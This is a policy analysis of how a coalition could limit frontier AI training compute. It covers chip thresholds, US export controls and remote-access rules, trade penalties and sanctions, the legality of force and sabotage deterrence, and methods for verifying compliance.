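MIRI's limit of 16 chips fits its ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, because an unregistered group of 16 chips would need five years to reach that level. The same group could reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which runs need approval, in 18 days. A hundred such groups working together could in theory reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days, although slow connections between them would lengthen the run.

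A ban on sales doesn't remove the chips an outsider already has. The MIRI team expects this stock to shrink as chips fail and become obsolete, but that may take years. If an outsider began with 10,000 H100s and lost a tenth of them every year, it would still have about 5,900 after five years, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 49 days. By then, a run of that size might produce a far more capable model, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given result.

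Newer chips shorten the times in the table. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, has a little over twice the peak speed at the same numerical precision. At the same efficiency, about 4,400 B200s could finish the run in the 29 days that 10,000 H100s would need. A limit on the number of chips would therefore loosen with each generation, so a treaty has to limit their combined speed, as MIRI's does.

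### The export controls of 2026

The United States already restricts chip sales to China, but for national security, not to enforce an AI agreement. Its controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment date from October 2022. By late 2026, the United States required licences to ship advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

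It has also relaxed some of the controls. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs them, stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies the change to Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. A condition in the Federal Register limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the number sold for use in the United States. In November President Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips", according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). He also suggested that Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips might go to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the best, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

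A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to close the loophole of renting chips abroad. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The rule also covers subsidiaries and intermediaries. If a data centre will not identify its customers, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

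BIS calculates its units by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it counts as about 15,800 units. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, which could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 38 days and one of 10²⁵ in just over a year. A Chinese company could rent that many without triggering the rule. That is too few for a frontier run but enough to break MIRI's limit. The company might also rent from several unconnected data centres, although BIS combines the capacity of centres that share work.

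The rule may face a legal challenge. BIS previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, and it supported a bill to extend its authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Members of an AI agreement could avoid this uncertainty by writing controls on rented computing power into their domestic laws from the start.

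### The San Francisco Declaration

The day before BIS released the rule, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. According to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the ten countries propose five working groups, including one on supply chains and another on security, and want to cooperate in enforcing "our respective policies". The declaration does not require them to ban any export or to supply each other with chips.

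It doesn't name China either, according to a source in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks*. But China's foreign ministry responded by opposing "closed, exclusive groupings", in VOA's paraphrase.

Signing the declaration did not exempt governments from American controls. BIS's new rule requires licences for most advanced chips bound for Singapore, along with Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil. It also restricts what foundries can make for chip designers without American approval. Israeli designers cannot qualify automatically and face immediate disruption unless they already have approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The declaration therefore does not offer the secure access to chips that MIRI and Belfield would use to attract members.

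Taiwan and the Netherlands, which control two of the most concentrated steps, were not among the declaration's first ten signatories. Both belong to Pax Silica, the initiative behind it. The Netherlands attended the initiative's founding meeting in December 2025 without signing, according to KBS World's *US-Led AI Supply Chain Coalition Resolves to Pursue Cooperation*, but had joined by June 2026.

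### If a small state stays out

A small state with no chip industry would struggle to train a frontier model if every chip supplier belonged to the agreement. Even with 10,000 H100s, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 290 days, and the state would have to find the chips, the electricity and replacements for chips that failed. Smugglers might supply some chips, but 10,000 would be hard to hide if members tracked production.

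A lower compute limit is harder for the coalition to enforce against an outsider, because fewer chips are enough to reach it. A small state could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP by running a thousand H100s for a month. At 2025 prices, the chips would cost about $31 million, which many governments and companies could afford. Coalition members would have to trace small shipments and know what the state had bought before the agreement began. They could also offer the state supervised access to their own clusters, which might meet its ordinary needs more cheaply than smuggling.

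### If China stays out

China can make its own AI chips, but not yet the best ones or as many as it wants. Its largest foundry, SMIC, has produced chips with fairly fine circuits on older lithography machines, which takes more steps and wastes more chips. The MIRI team says that China is trying to replicate every part of the supply chain but is progressing slowly. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official responsible for export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Kessler had reason to stress the success of his own government's controls, and production has probably grown since then.

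Even that output would be enough for a large run. If each Huawei chip did half the useful work of an H100, 200,000 of them would equal 100,000 H100s and could complete 10²⁵ FLOP in three days. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy all of them for 290 days. A coalition that included the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could therefore slow China's largest runs and limit their number, but could not keep them below 10²⁵ FLOP. In Gan's model of the two countries, slower growth in the follower's research capacity delayed its catching up by little more than a month.

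China can retaliate against the same supply chain. It accounts for about 60 per cent of the world's rare-earth mining, 90 per cent of processing and 94 per cent of permanent magnets, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration*. In January 2026 it restricted exports to Japan, partly because of the Japanese prime minister's remarks on Taiwan. CSIS reports that Chinese rare-earth shipments to Japan fell by 78 per cent in the first two months. China has suspended other rare-earth controls until 10 January 2027. After the November chip rule, its commerce ministry threatened new countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

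A coalition planning to cut off China's chip supply would therefore need its own stocks of these materials, or other suppliers, before the ban began. It would also need a way to share the losses of any member that China singled out.

### If the United States stays out

The remaining suppliers could seriously damage American AI development, but slowly. Taiwan could stop shipping processors, which would have the quickest effect. South Korea could withhold memory, leaving Nvidia dependent on Micron, an American company that has made most of its advanced memory in Taiwan and Japan. The Netherlands could refuse to sell or service lithography machines, and Japan could withhold the light-sensitive chemicals and coating machines that foundries use. TSMC has begun making Nvidia processors in Arizona, but its plants there also need Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals.

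A ban would leave American developers with the chips they already have, so they could still repeat any run they can carry out today. If their stock would otherwise double every six months, as Gan assumes, then after a year of a complete ban they would have a quarter of the chips they had expected. Members could inspect American-owned data centres on their own territory, but in November Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, which would leave members with fewer chips to inspect.

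American law could make the ban hard to sustain. Under its foreign direct product rules, the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. BIS used this authority to control ASML's machines until the Dutch government introduced similar restrictions. It could cut TSMC off from American design software and chipmaking machines, or ASML from the light sources that its subsidiary makes in California. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would extend American restrictions on chipmaking equipment to partner states' exports.

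But these rules can only block sales, not force a foreign company to sell. If the United States cut off TSMC's access to software or ASML's supply of parts, it would also reduce the supply of chips to its own developers. Tariffs or threats to withdraw military support from the suppliers' countries would avoid that problem. Taiwan depends on the United States for weapons, and South Korea and Japan host American troops.

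Forethought suggests that middle powers could threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead, though it concedes that this is far outside what governments now consider acceptable. Its aim is to secure access to American AI, not to limit training. In a compute agreement, the threat would help limit training only if China were a member and accepted inspections. Otherwise the coalition would slow one outsider's AI development by supplying chips to another.

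The four suppliers have the technical means to pressure the United States, but all of them work with Washington in Pax Silica and show little sign of the political will to do it. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* notes that the arrangement is not binding. It would therefore not prevent the suppliers from changing course. They might do so if an American model caused a disaster on their territory, but any supplier would probably need a promise of support from the others before going first.

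### Whether denial makes an outsider more independent

Critics argue that refusing to sell chips encourages an outsider to make its own and removes a reason for it to join later. CSIS found that the American controls led China to speed up its work on substitutes and united Chinese organizations that had been less committed to that work. In 2025 the United States restricted sales of chip-design software for a few weeks. Beijing redirected money to Chinese suppliers and kept doing so after the restriction ended, so even a short ban can cause a lasting loss of influence.

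But China wanted technological independence long before 2022, so the controls didn't create that ambition, and it is hard to know how much they sped up its pursuit. Selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American suppliers for its next purchase, but could also give it enough chips for a very large training run. If Nvidia sold a million H200s to American customers, the January rule would let it sell another 500,000 to China. The H200 is about as fast as the H100 and has more memory, so those 500,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 58 days.

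The objection is stronger when applied to later membership. American controls depend on where a company has its headquarters, so China cannot escape them by regulating its developers well. It has got chips by other means. In June 2025 it agreed to license exports of rare earths, and the United States agreed to permit licensed sales of Nvidia's H20. An outsider might conclude that retaliation is a better way to get chips than joining an agreement. Members may also doubt the coalition's resolve. CSIS says allies fear bearing the cost of controls that Washington later trades away.

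According to SIPRI, China applied in the 2000s to three international groups that coordinate export controls on weapons and related goods. Their members doubted its record on proliferation, the applications stalled, and this exclusion made China less interested in joining. Belfield's agreement would avoid part of this problem by basing certification on a state's AI rules. China would still have to believe that the inspectors would judge it fairly and that members would sell it chips if it passed.

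The chip dispute has not stopped the two governments from talking. On 20 November, a day after the remote-access rule took effect, Trump said he and Xi had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" on AI, WGCU reports, though he gave no details. An offer of chips in return for verified limits would be worth most to China while it cannot make enough of its own. If the coalition waits until Chinese foundries have caught up, it will have to offer something else.

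## Trade measures, sanctions and force against states that stay out

Besides controlling access to chips, a coalition can reserve other benefits for its members, restrict outsiders' access to its markets, impose sanctions and, in the extreme case, sabotage or attack a dangerous project. Trade restrictions helped bring every state into the ozone treaty, but a major power can sometimes escape such pressure. In January 2026 the United States won an exemption from a penalty in the global minimum tax, which more than 140 governments support. An AI coalition facing a major power would be closer to the tax case than to the ozone treaty.

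### Benefits for members only

Outsiders benefit from the safety that members' restraint creates even if they contribute nothing, so a coalition that wants to attract them needs other benefits it can withhold. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) calls such a group a club. Its members share the cost of something they all value, each gains more than it pays, and they can exclude or penalize outsiders at little cost to themselves.

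Supervised compute suits a club because a data centre's operator can turn outsiders away. Besides this compute, the MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes giving poorer members technical help and funding places in safer research for former AI developers. The funding would make those developers more expensive for an outsider to hire.

These benefits are worth most to countries with few chips. The United States and China already have most of the world's compute and would gain little from using someone else's. Safe applications are also hard to reserve for members. Brookings notes that near-frontier Chinese models with open weights cost very little to obtain. An outsider that can download a good model loses little by going without the coalition's. Benefits alone could attract many small states, but probably not the United States or China.

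### A tariff on everything an outsider sells

Nordhaus argues that without an agreement, each country has reason to price carbon only at its own share of the damage, so each of ten equal countries would charge 10 per cent of the price that is best for the world. With the actual distribution of national incomes, he puts the average at about 12 per cent. Voluntary coalitions barely help, because the stable ones in his simple model have two or three members, and ten countries grouped in pairs would still charge only 20 per cent of that best price.

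Nordhaus's proposed club sets a minimum carbon price, for example $25 per ton of carbon dioxide. Its members put the same percentage tariff on all imports from countries that do not adopt that price. A country gains by staying out only if the tariff costs it less than the carbon price would. He calculates that a relatively low tariff brings high participation as long as the carbon price is no more than $50 per ton. A more demanding agreement needs a heavier penalty, as in Barrett's ten-state example.

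A compute limit would demand a lot of a leading state. If every other country put a 5 per cent tariff on the roughly $2 trillion of goods the United States exports each year, and American exporters absorbed the whole cost, they would lose about $100 billion a year. Brookings puts the expected capital spending of five American technology companies in 2026 at more than $700 billion, much of it for AI infrastructure. The two figures measure different things, but a country that invests this much to stay ahead would probably not stop because of a 5 per cent tariff. The same tariff would do more harm to a small country that exports half of what it produces.

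A club can also require less of some states than of others. Iverson (2024) adds a second tier to Nordhaus's club. Countries in this tier avoid tariffs if they price carbon at a fixed fraction of the first tier's average price. This gives first-tier countries a reason to raise their own prices, because the second tier must then raise its prices too. In Iverson's calculations, a first tier of the United States and the EU is stable and cuts emissions four and a half times as much as countries would without coordination, though only a third as much as would be best for the world. An AI agreement could likewise require states with few chips only to report them. But Iverson's result depends on the United States being in the first tier, and an AI coalition may not include it.

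### The ozone treaty's ban on trade

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force. Members later banned exports to those states too, as well as imports from them of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. They also considered banning imports of goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a controlled solvent, but decided this was impractical.

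The ban discouraged manufacturers from moving to countries outside the treaty, and it penalized any country that wanted to sell refrigerators abroad without joining. Countries that had not joined were exempt if they showed the members that they kept to the same limits. By September 2009 every UN member had ratified the protocol. The trade ban was one reason, but industry had also developed substitutes, and a fund helped developing countries pay for the change.

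The MIRI team proposes an equivalent for AI, a ban on importing AI services from non-members. It would protect companies in member states from less careful competitors, giving them less reason to lobby their governments not to join. Members could block a foreign chatbot or refuse to let businesses rent a foreign model. But many products made with AI would be hard to ban, like the electronics in the ozone case, because a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used a forbidden model to design a car. The ban could also burden members more than the ozone rules did. Refrigerators with substitute chemicals still keep food cold, but members under a compute limit might have to give up models better than their own.

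### Certified states and the European market

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes restricting trade according to how well each state regulates AI. An international organization would check each state's rules against a common standard and certify states rather than individual companies. Members would refuse goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified states, and could deny those states AI chips.

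Aviation has a similar system. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how governments oversee their airlines, and the United States stops airlines from adding US routes if their government falls short of the organization's standards. Flights are easy to observe, but a manufacturer can easily hide which AI model it used. Certification therefore works better for chips and AI services, which members can trace to a seller. Its advantage over a political alliance is that a state qualifies by regulating well, but members would still have to refuse a certificate to a major power with weak rules.

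The EU already applies its law to foreign developers without a treaty. Its AI Act covers any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and some foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. Most foreign developers of general-purpose models must appoint a representative there. The European Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require them to withdraw a model.

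According to Brookings, the prospect of selling in Europe has changed how large American technology companies behave. But a company can train a model of any size elsewhere and keep it out of Europe, and a military programme may have nothing to sell there. EU law therefore protects European users better than it restrains foreign training.

### What trade law allows

Members of the World Trade Organization must generally charge the same tariffs on each other's goods, so a tariff aimed at outsiders needs an exception. The main one, Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, lets a state take measures "it considers necessary" for its essential security, but only in listed circumstances, which include war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019, in a dispute over Russian restrictions on Ukrainian trade, a panel ruled that panels may decide whether such an emergency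 exists. Panels in 2022 rejected the American claim that security justified tariffs on steel and aluminium.

Under trade law, members could defend a ban on dangerous AI services more easily than a tariff on all of an outsider's goods, especially after a serious incident. In practice, trade law would not stop either measure. The World Trade Organization's appeals body has lacked enough judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. For the same reason, members could expect little legal protection if the outsider retaliated.

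### How the United States escaped the minimum tax

In October 2021 more than 130 governments agreed that large multinational groups should pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits in each country where they operate. Fenwick, an American law firm, explains how governments collect the difference when a group pays less. Suppose a subsidiary earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent. The group owes another €10 million, which governments can claim in this order:

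1. The country where the subsidiary earned the profit can collect it through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If that country does not, the parent company's country can collect it under the income inclusion rule.
3. If neither does, other countries where the group has subsidiaries can collect it under the undertaxed profits rule, the backstop.

A government that stayed out could not save its companies this money, because other governments would collect it. Penalties often hurt the countries that impose them, as a trade ban does by losing them some business, but the backstop brought revenue to the countries that applied it.

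The United States accepted the plan in 2021 but never put it into law. In January 2025 President Trump declared that it had no force there. That May the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised taxes on investors from countries that applied the backstop to American companies. In June the G7 governments agreed to exclude corporate groups with American parent companies, and Congress dropped the proposed tax.

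On 5 January 2026 the OECD, the organization of mostly rich countries that runs the negotiations, announced that 147 governments had accepted the exemption, according to the accounting firm RSM. The official reason was that American law already taxes domestic and foreign profits strictly enough (Mayer Brown, 2026). Other countries with comparable rules may qualify, but so far only the United States has. The European Commission confirmed that EU states should apply the arrangement, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Pillar Two side-by-side arrangements* (2026).

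EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026) reports that American groups became exempt from the income inclusion rule and the backstop for financial years beginning in 2026. Until then, a temporary rule had exempted their US profits from the backstop. Members therefore gave up the most important part of the penalty before using it, and nobody knows whether it would have changed American policy.

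American companies are only partly exempt from the minimum tax. They still owe domestic top-up taxes in countries that have them, and the exemption does not cover 2024 or 2025, as Grant Thornton notes. Milin and Georges, in *The OECD's “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, consider the result flawed but better than the end of the tax. They write for the FACT Coalition, which campaigns against tax havens.

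An AI coalition might face pressure to make the same compromise and accept American domestic regulation as equivalent to its own rules. This would do more damage than in the tax case, where governments lose some revenue from one country's companies but collect the rest. A compute limit that exempts the country with the most compute would let most of the largest runs continue.

Governments might also resist retaliation harder over AI. Giving in on the tax dispute lost them only some revenue, and a government that feared a catastrophe would presumably put up with more. Even so, wide membership and a penalty that paid for itself were not enough to keep the minimum tax's members committed to the penalty.

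### Retaliation against members

Brookings expects the United States to react even if middle powers only try to build some AI capacity of their own. Washington could attach conditions to licences for advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, use military ties to discourage governments from taking part, or impose semiconductor tariffs on security grounds. DGAP, a German foreign policy institute, reports that Trump already uses tariffs to change the behaviour of major trading partners, including the EU.

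Brookings also describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August 2026, telling governments that they cannot combine Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain initiative, with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target is WAICO, the organization that China hosts, but the draft does not name China and its wording could cover an independent compute agreement. Reuters could not establish when or whether the department would send the letter.

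In June 2026 the United States cut off foreign access to two AI models within hours. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access, including its foreign employees in the United States. To comply, the company disabled both models for all customers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Brookings explains that the company could not check users' nationalities in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

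Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a report in which Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic maintained that weaker models could find the same software flaws. The order was not retaliation against an agreement, but it applied to citizens of allied as well as rival countries, and a coalition that tried to penalize the United States would have to expect a similar one.

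A court might limit this power. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented and notes that the department had long advised that remote access to software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The order also harmed the United States, because American users lost access too. If developers learn to check nationality, a future order could exclude only foreigners and would do the United States less harm.

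Members can prepare by stockpiling chips, buying from several suppliers and using software they can move between providers, as Brookings recommends. They can also insure each other. Suppose American retaliation cost a member with 2 per cent of world GDP 5 per cent of its income. A coalition with 30 per cent of world GDP could cover the loss with about 0.33 per cent of its combined income. Such insurance would make singling out one member less effective, but it would not help if the United States retaliated against all of them at once.

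### Sanctions that tighten in steps

The middle-power draft defines several levels of dangerous AI research and sets a penalty for each in advance. Members begin with export controls on AI hardware and software and a ban on AI services from outsiders. If an outsider's research becomes more dangerous, they move to targeted sanctions, then to a broad embargo, and finally to complete economic isolation. Members are meant to act together at each step, so that the outsider knows what to expect and cannot blame any one member for the decision.

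Penalties can also apply to individuals. The MIRI draft would forbid anyone in a member state to fund, teach, equip or otherwise help banned research anywhere. The MIRI team thinks researchers who move to a non-member state to continue such work should risk arrest. This would reduce the movement of banned research to non-member states, although researchers would be safe from arrest as long as they stayed there.

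The MIRI team uses North Korea and Iran as examples of how states can deal with a country that pursues a dangerous technology, but the evidence from them is mixed. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief from most UN sanctions, nine years after the Security Council first imposed sanctions. In Gan's example, by comparison, a halted leader has about twelve months before a rival catches up. North Korea and Iran also have far smaller economies than the United States or China.

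One of the middle-power draft's authors thinks the harshest economic measures could slow a superpower's programme and give members time to prepare a military deterrent. Sanctions might slow the programme by making chips and other equipment scarce, even if they did not change the superpower's policy. But they might also convince its government that it needed superintelligence sooner, since a decisive lead would let it ignore the sanctions.

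### Force under the two drafts

Both drafts ultimately provide for the possible use of force. The middle-power draft would treat the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, so that members could claim a right of self-defence. The MIRI draft, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, contains a more detailed procedure.

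If one member suspects another of breaking the rules, the accused must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the member give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". But the Council needs consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

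Article XII lets any member act on its own if it has credible evidence that a state, whether or not it is a member, is building superintelligence or is about to. Except in an emergency, the member should first try trade restrictions, restrictions on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. If these fail, it may sabotage the project through a cyberattack, seize chips or destroy facilities. It must announce what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not seize territory or overthrow the government. The Council reviews the attack afterwards.

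MIRI argues that an explicit threat deters better than an implied one and makes it possible to set limits on the use of force. But the attacker decides whether the evidence is credible. A government could use the article as a pretext to attack a rival's ordinary data centres, and if that government were the United States or China, it could block the Council's criticism. Members also promise not to treat a proper protective action as aggression, but that promise doesn't bind states outside the agreement.

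### The UN Charter and self-defence

The UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another, except when the Security Council authorizes it or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an authorization, so the drafts rely on self-defence. But training a model is not an armed attack, and Wentker, an international lawyer, describes self-defence as a right of the state that is the victim of one.

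Some lawyers and governments also accept force against an attack that has not yet begun, but the traditional standard requires that the need for force be immediate and overwhelming. A training run that might lead to a dangerous system months later would probably not meet that standard. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq.

Members of an agreement cannot use it to create an exception to the UN Charter's ban on force, because under Article 103 a state's duties under the Charter override its duties under any other treaty. Economic sanctions are easier to justify because most states do not count them as force. The legality of cyber sabotage depends largely on how much physical damage it does.

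These rules don't always stop governments. The MIRI draft cites the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and the earlier Stuxnet cyberattack on its enrichment equipment. An attack without a clear legal basis might still divide the coalition, because some members would refuse to support it.

### Attacking a state with nuclear weapons

The MIRI draft's examples of military action concern Iraq and Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons. The United States and China do. Suppose members consider a nuclear war and an AI catastrophe equally bad. An attack then reduces the overall danger only if:

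chance the attack works × chance the programme would cause a catastrophe > added chance of nuclear war

If an attack has a 50 per cent chance of stopping a programme that has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, it reduces the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. The attack makes matters worse if it raises the chance of nuclear war by more than that. The benefit is smaller if the attack only delays the programme.

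Much of the disagreement about force comes from different estimates of the danger. MIRI expects superintelligence to cause human extinction, so it can accept a considerable risk of war to prevent it, but a government that puts the danger at 10 per cent cannot. A state outside the agreement that knows the members' estimates may therefore not believe their threat to use force. Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine have restrained Western military aid without ending it, and members of an AI coalition would probably be at least as cautious about bombing a data centre in China or the United States.

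### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals can deter each other without a treaty. They expect no major power to stand by while another gains a decisive lead. Each would spy on its rivals' projects and sabotage any that came too close to such a lead, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, with attacks on power supplies or data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To make it more stable, they want governments to explain in advance how they would respond and to build data centres away from cities.

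The idea matters for a partial agreement because it could restrain a state that has promised nothing. Sabotage would not have to be certain to succeed. In Aarne and Petrie's example, a state with a 90 per cent chance of winning a race expects about 1.2 from racing and 1 from restraint. If successful sabotage would leave it with nothing, these are the chances of sabotage needed to make restraint the better choice:

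| Value of winning | Chance of successful sabotage needed |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 18% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 10 | 88% |

Deterrence is therefore weakest when a government thinks superintelligence would be decisive, the case in which its rivals fear it most.

Critics also question the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence threatens a response to an attack that everyone can see, whereas sabotage has to come before a capability exists, and governments may disagree about when a project has become too dangerous. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, a race to build it makes war between great powers more likely. A state that expects to fall behind has reason to strike early, and one that expects to be attacked has reason to hide its project or move it underground.

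*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), another MIRI paper, treats secrecy as a serious obstacle. A threat of sabotage cannot deter a project that nobody else can find, and without early agreements against secrecy, governments may not trust each other not to have one. The paper suggests that the major powers start by tracking the location of all AI chips. An outside state that refused a compute limit might still accept tracking, because it could keep training. If it refused tracking too, the members would have to find its data centres themselves.

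## Verifying members and watching outsiders who admit no inspectors

A coalition can ask its members to prove that they are complying, because they have agreed to open their data centres, and inspectors can settle many questions with a count or a visit. An outsider has not agreed to this, so members have to estimate what it is doing from what they can observe, and they can usually establish only how likely something is.

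*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, divides what a member must prove into two claims: that the large-scale computing it has declared follows the rules, and that it has left none out. Inspectors can compare a declaration with the machines at a declared site, but showing that the declaration is complete is harder because they cannot visit sites they do not know about.

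### From declaration to inspection

The MIRI draft would give each member 120 days to register its large groups of chips. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers, and how they are connected. Members would update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified that it had been destroyed.

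Inspectors could then compare the register with chipmakers' delivery records:

unexplained chips = delivered − certified destroyed − declared

Suppose a member has received 60,000 H100s, has certificates of destruction for 5,000 and declares 52,000. It would have to account for the missing 3,000, which are only 5 per cent of the chips it received but could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 97 days.

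Inspectors need a visit or a video link to check that declared chips are in place. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established but invasive. Video inspection is almost as well established and intrudes mainly while the equipment is set up. The paper suggests that governments should practise these methods on exported chips, which would help them enforce export rules now and prepare for an AI agreement later.

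Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. The MIRI draft would let them use sealed cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun declared jobs to see whether the results match. If these checks were not enough, the member would have to switch the chips off. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to inspect civilian nuclear sites.

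Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware-based methods by how close they are to use. These are some of the ratings:

| Question | Method | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Are the declared chips there? | Visits to data centres | Available now |
| Where is a chip? | Timing its replies to servers at known places | Needs engineering |
| Is a data centre training AI? | Software that classifies its activity | Available if the operator cooperates |
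| How many FLOP has a chip performed? | A tamper-resistant meter on the chip | Needs research |
| Did training happen as declared? | A cryptographic record of the run | Needs research |

The software for classifying activity has reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests, but most of its warnings can still be false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are training runs, and the software classifies 95 per cent of each kind of job correctly. It would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so only 16 per cent of its warnings would be correct. Inspectors would have to check each warning by other means.

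Under the MIRI draft, any member could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to allow it within 24 hours of approval. But the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own sites, just as they could veto a finding. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which MIRI took as its model, has a safer rule, under which the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

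Staff can reveal violations that hardware inspections might miss. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for officials to follow many of their careers. Inspectors would interview researchers, whose own country could have an official present. Members would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

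Even a complete inspection would not show that a model is safe. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can repeat, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds no comparable way to detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens. Inspectors could confirm that a training run stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP, but they could not confirm that this limit was safe.

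### Checking a computation without reading it

Developers and armies will not willingly show rivals their code and data. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, propose a way to check them in confidence:

1. Members install narrow-purpose devices in each data centre's network. From the data that pass through, a device computes a commitment, a short string that identifies the data without revealing them.
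2. The developer hands over these strings and keeps the data.
3. The two sides build and guard a neutral data centre together. The developer later sends its data there, and software confirms that they match the strings.
4. Programs inside the neutral data centre test whether the computation followed the rules. Only the result comes out, for example that a run stayed below the limit.

Inspectors would also have to examine the original data centre and keep monitoring it to ensure that the devices record all relevant traffic. Another version of the scheme replaces the network devices with confidential computing, a feature of some existing AI chips that can prove which program ran on private data. Members could use both versions, so that a flaw in one would not defeat the whole check.

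Harack and colleagues made deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They supposed, for instance, that developers can spread a training run over many small data centres and that a treaty must cover military and intelligence agencies. They judged five kinds of agreement as follows:

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
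| Share chips or knowledge of risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A compute limit belongs in the fourth row. The network devices might take as little as several months to design, build and install, while new functions inside the chips would take several years. Both forecasts assume that governments make a serious effort. The report leaves open how expensive and difficult the network scheme would be on a large scale. Baker and colleagues are also optimistic in the long run, but they expect that states could evade the technical checks until research has advanced substantially. The two studies share an author, so their agreement is not fully independent.

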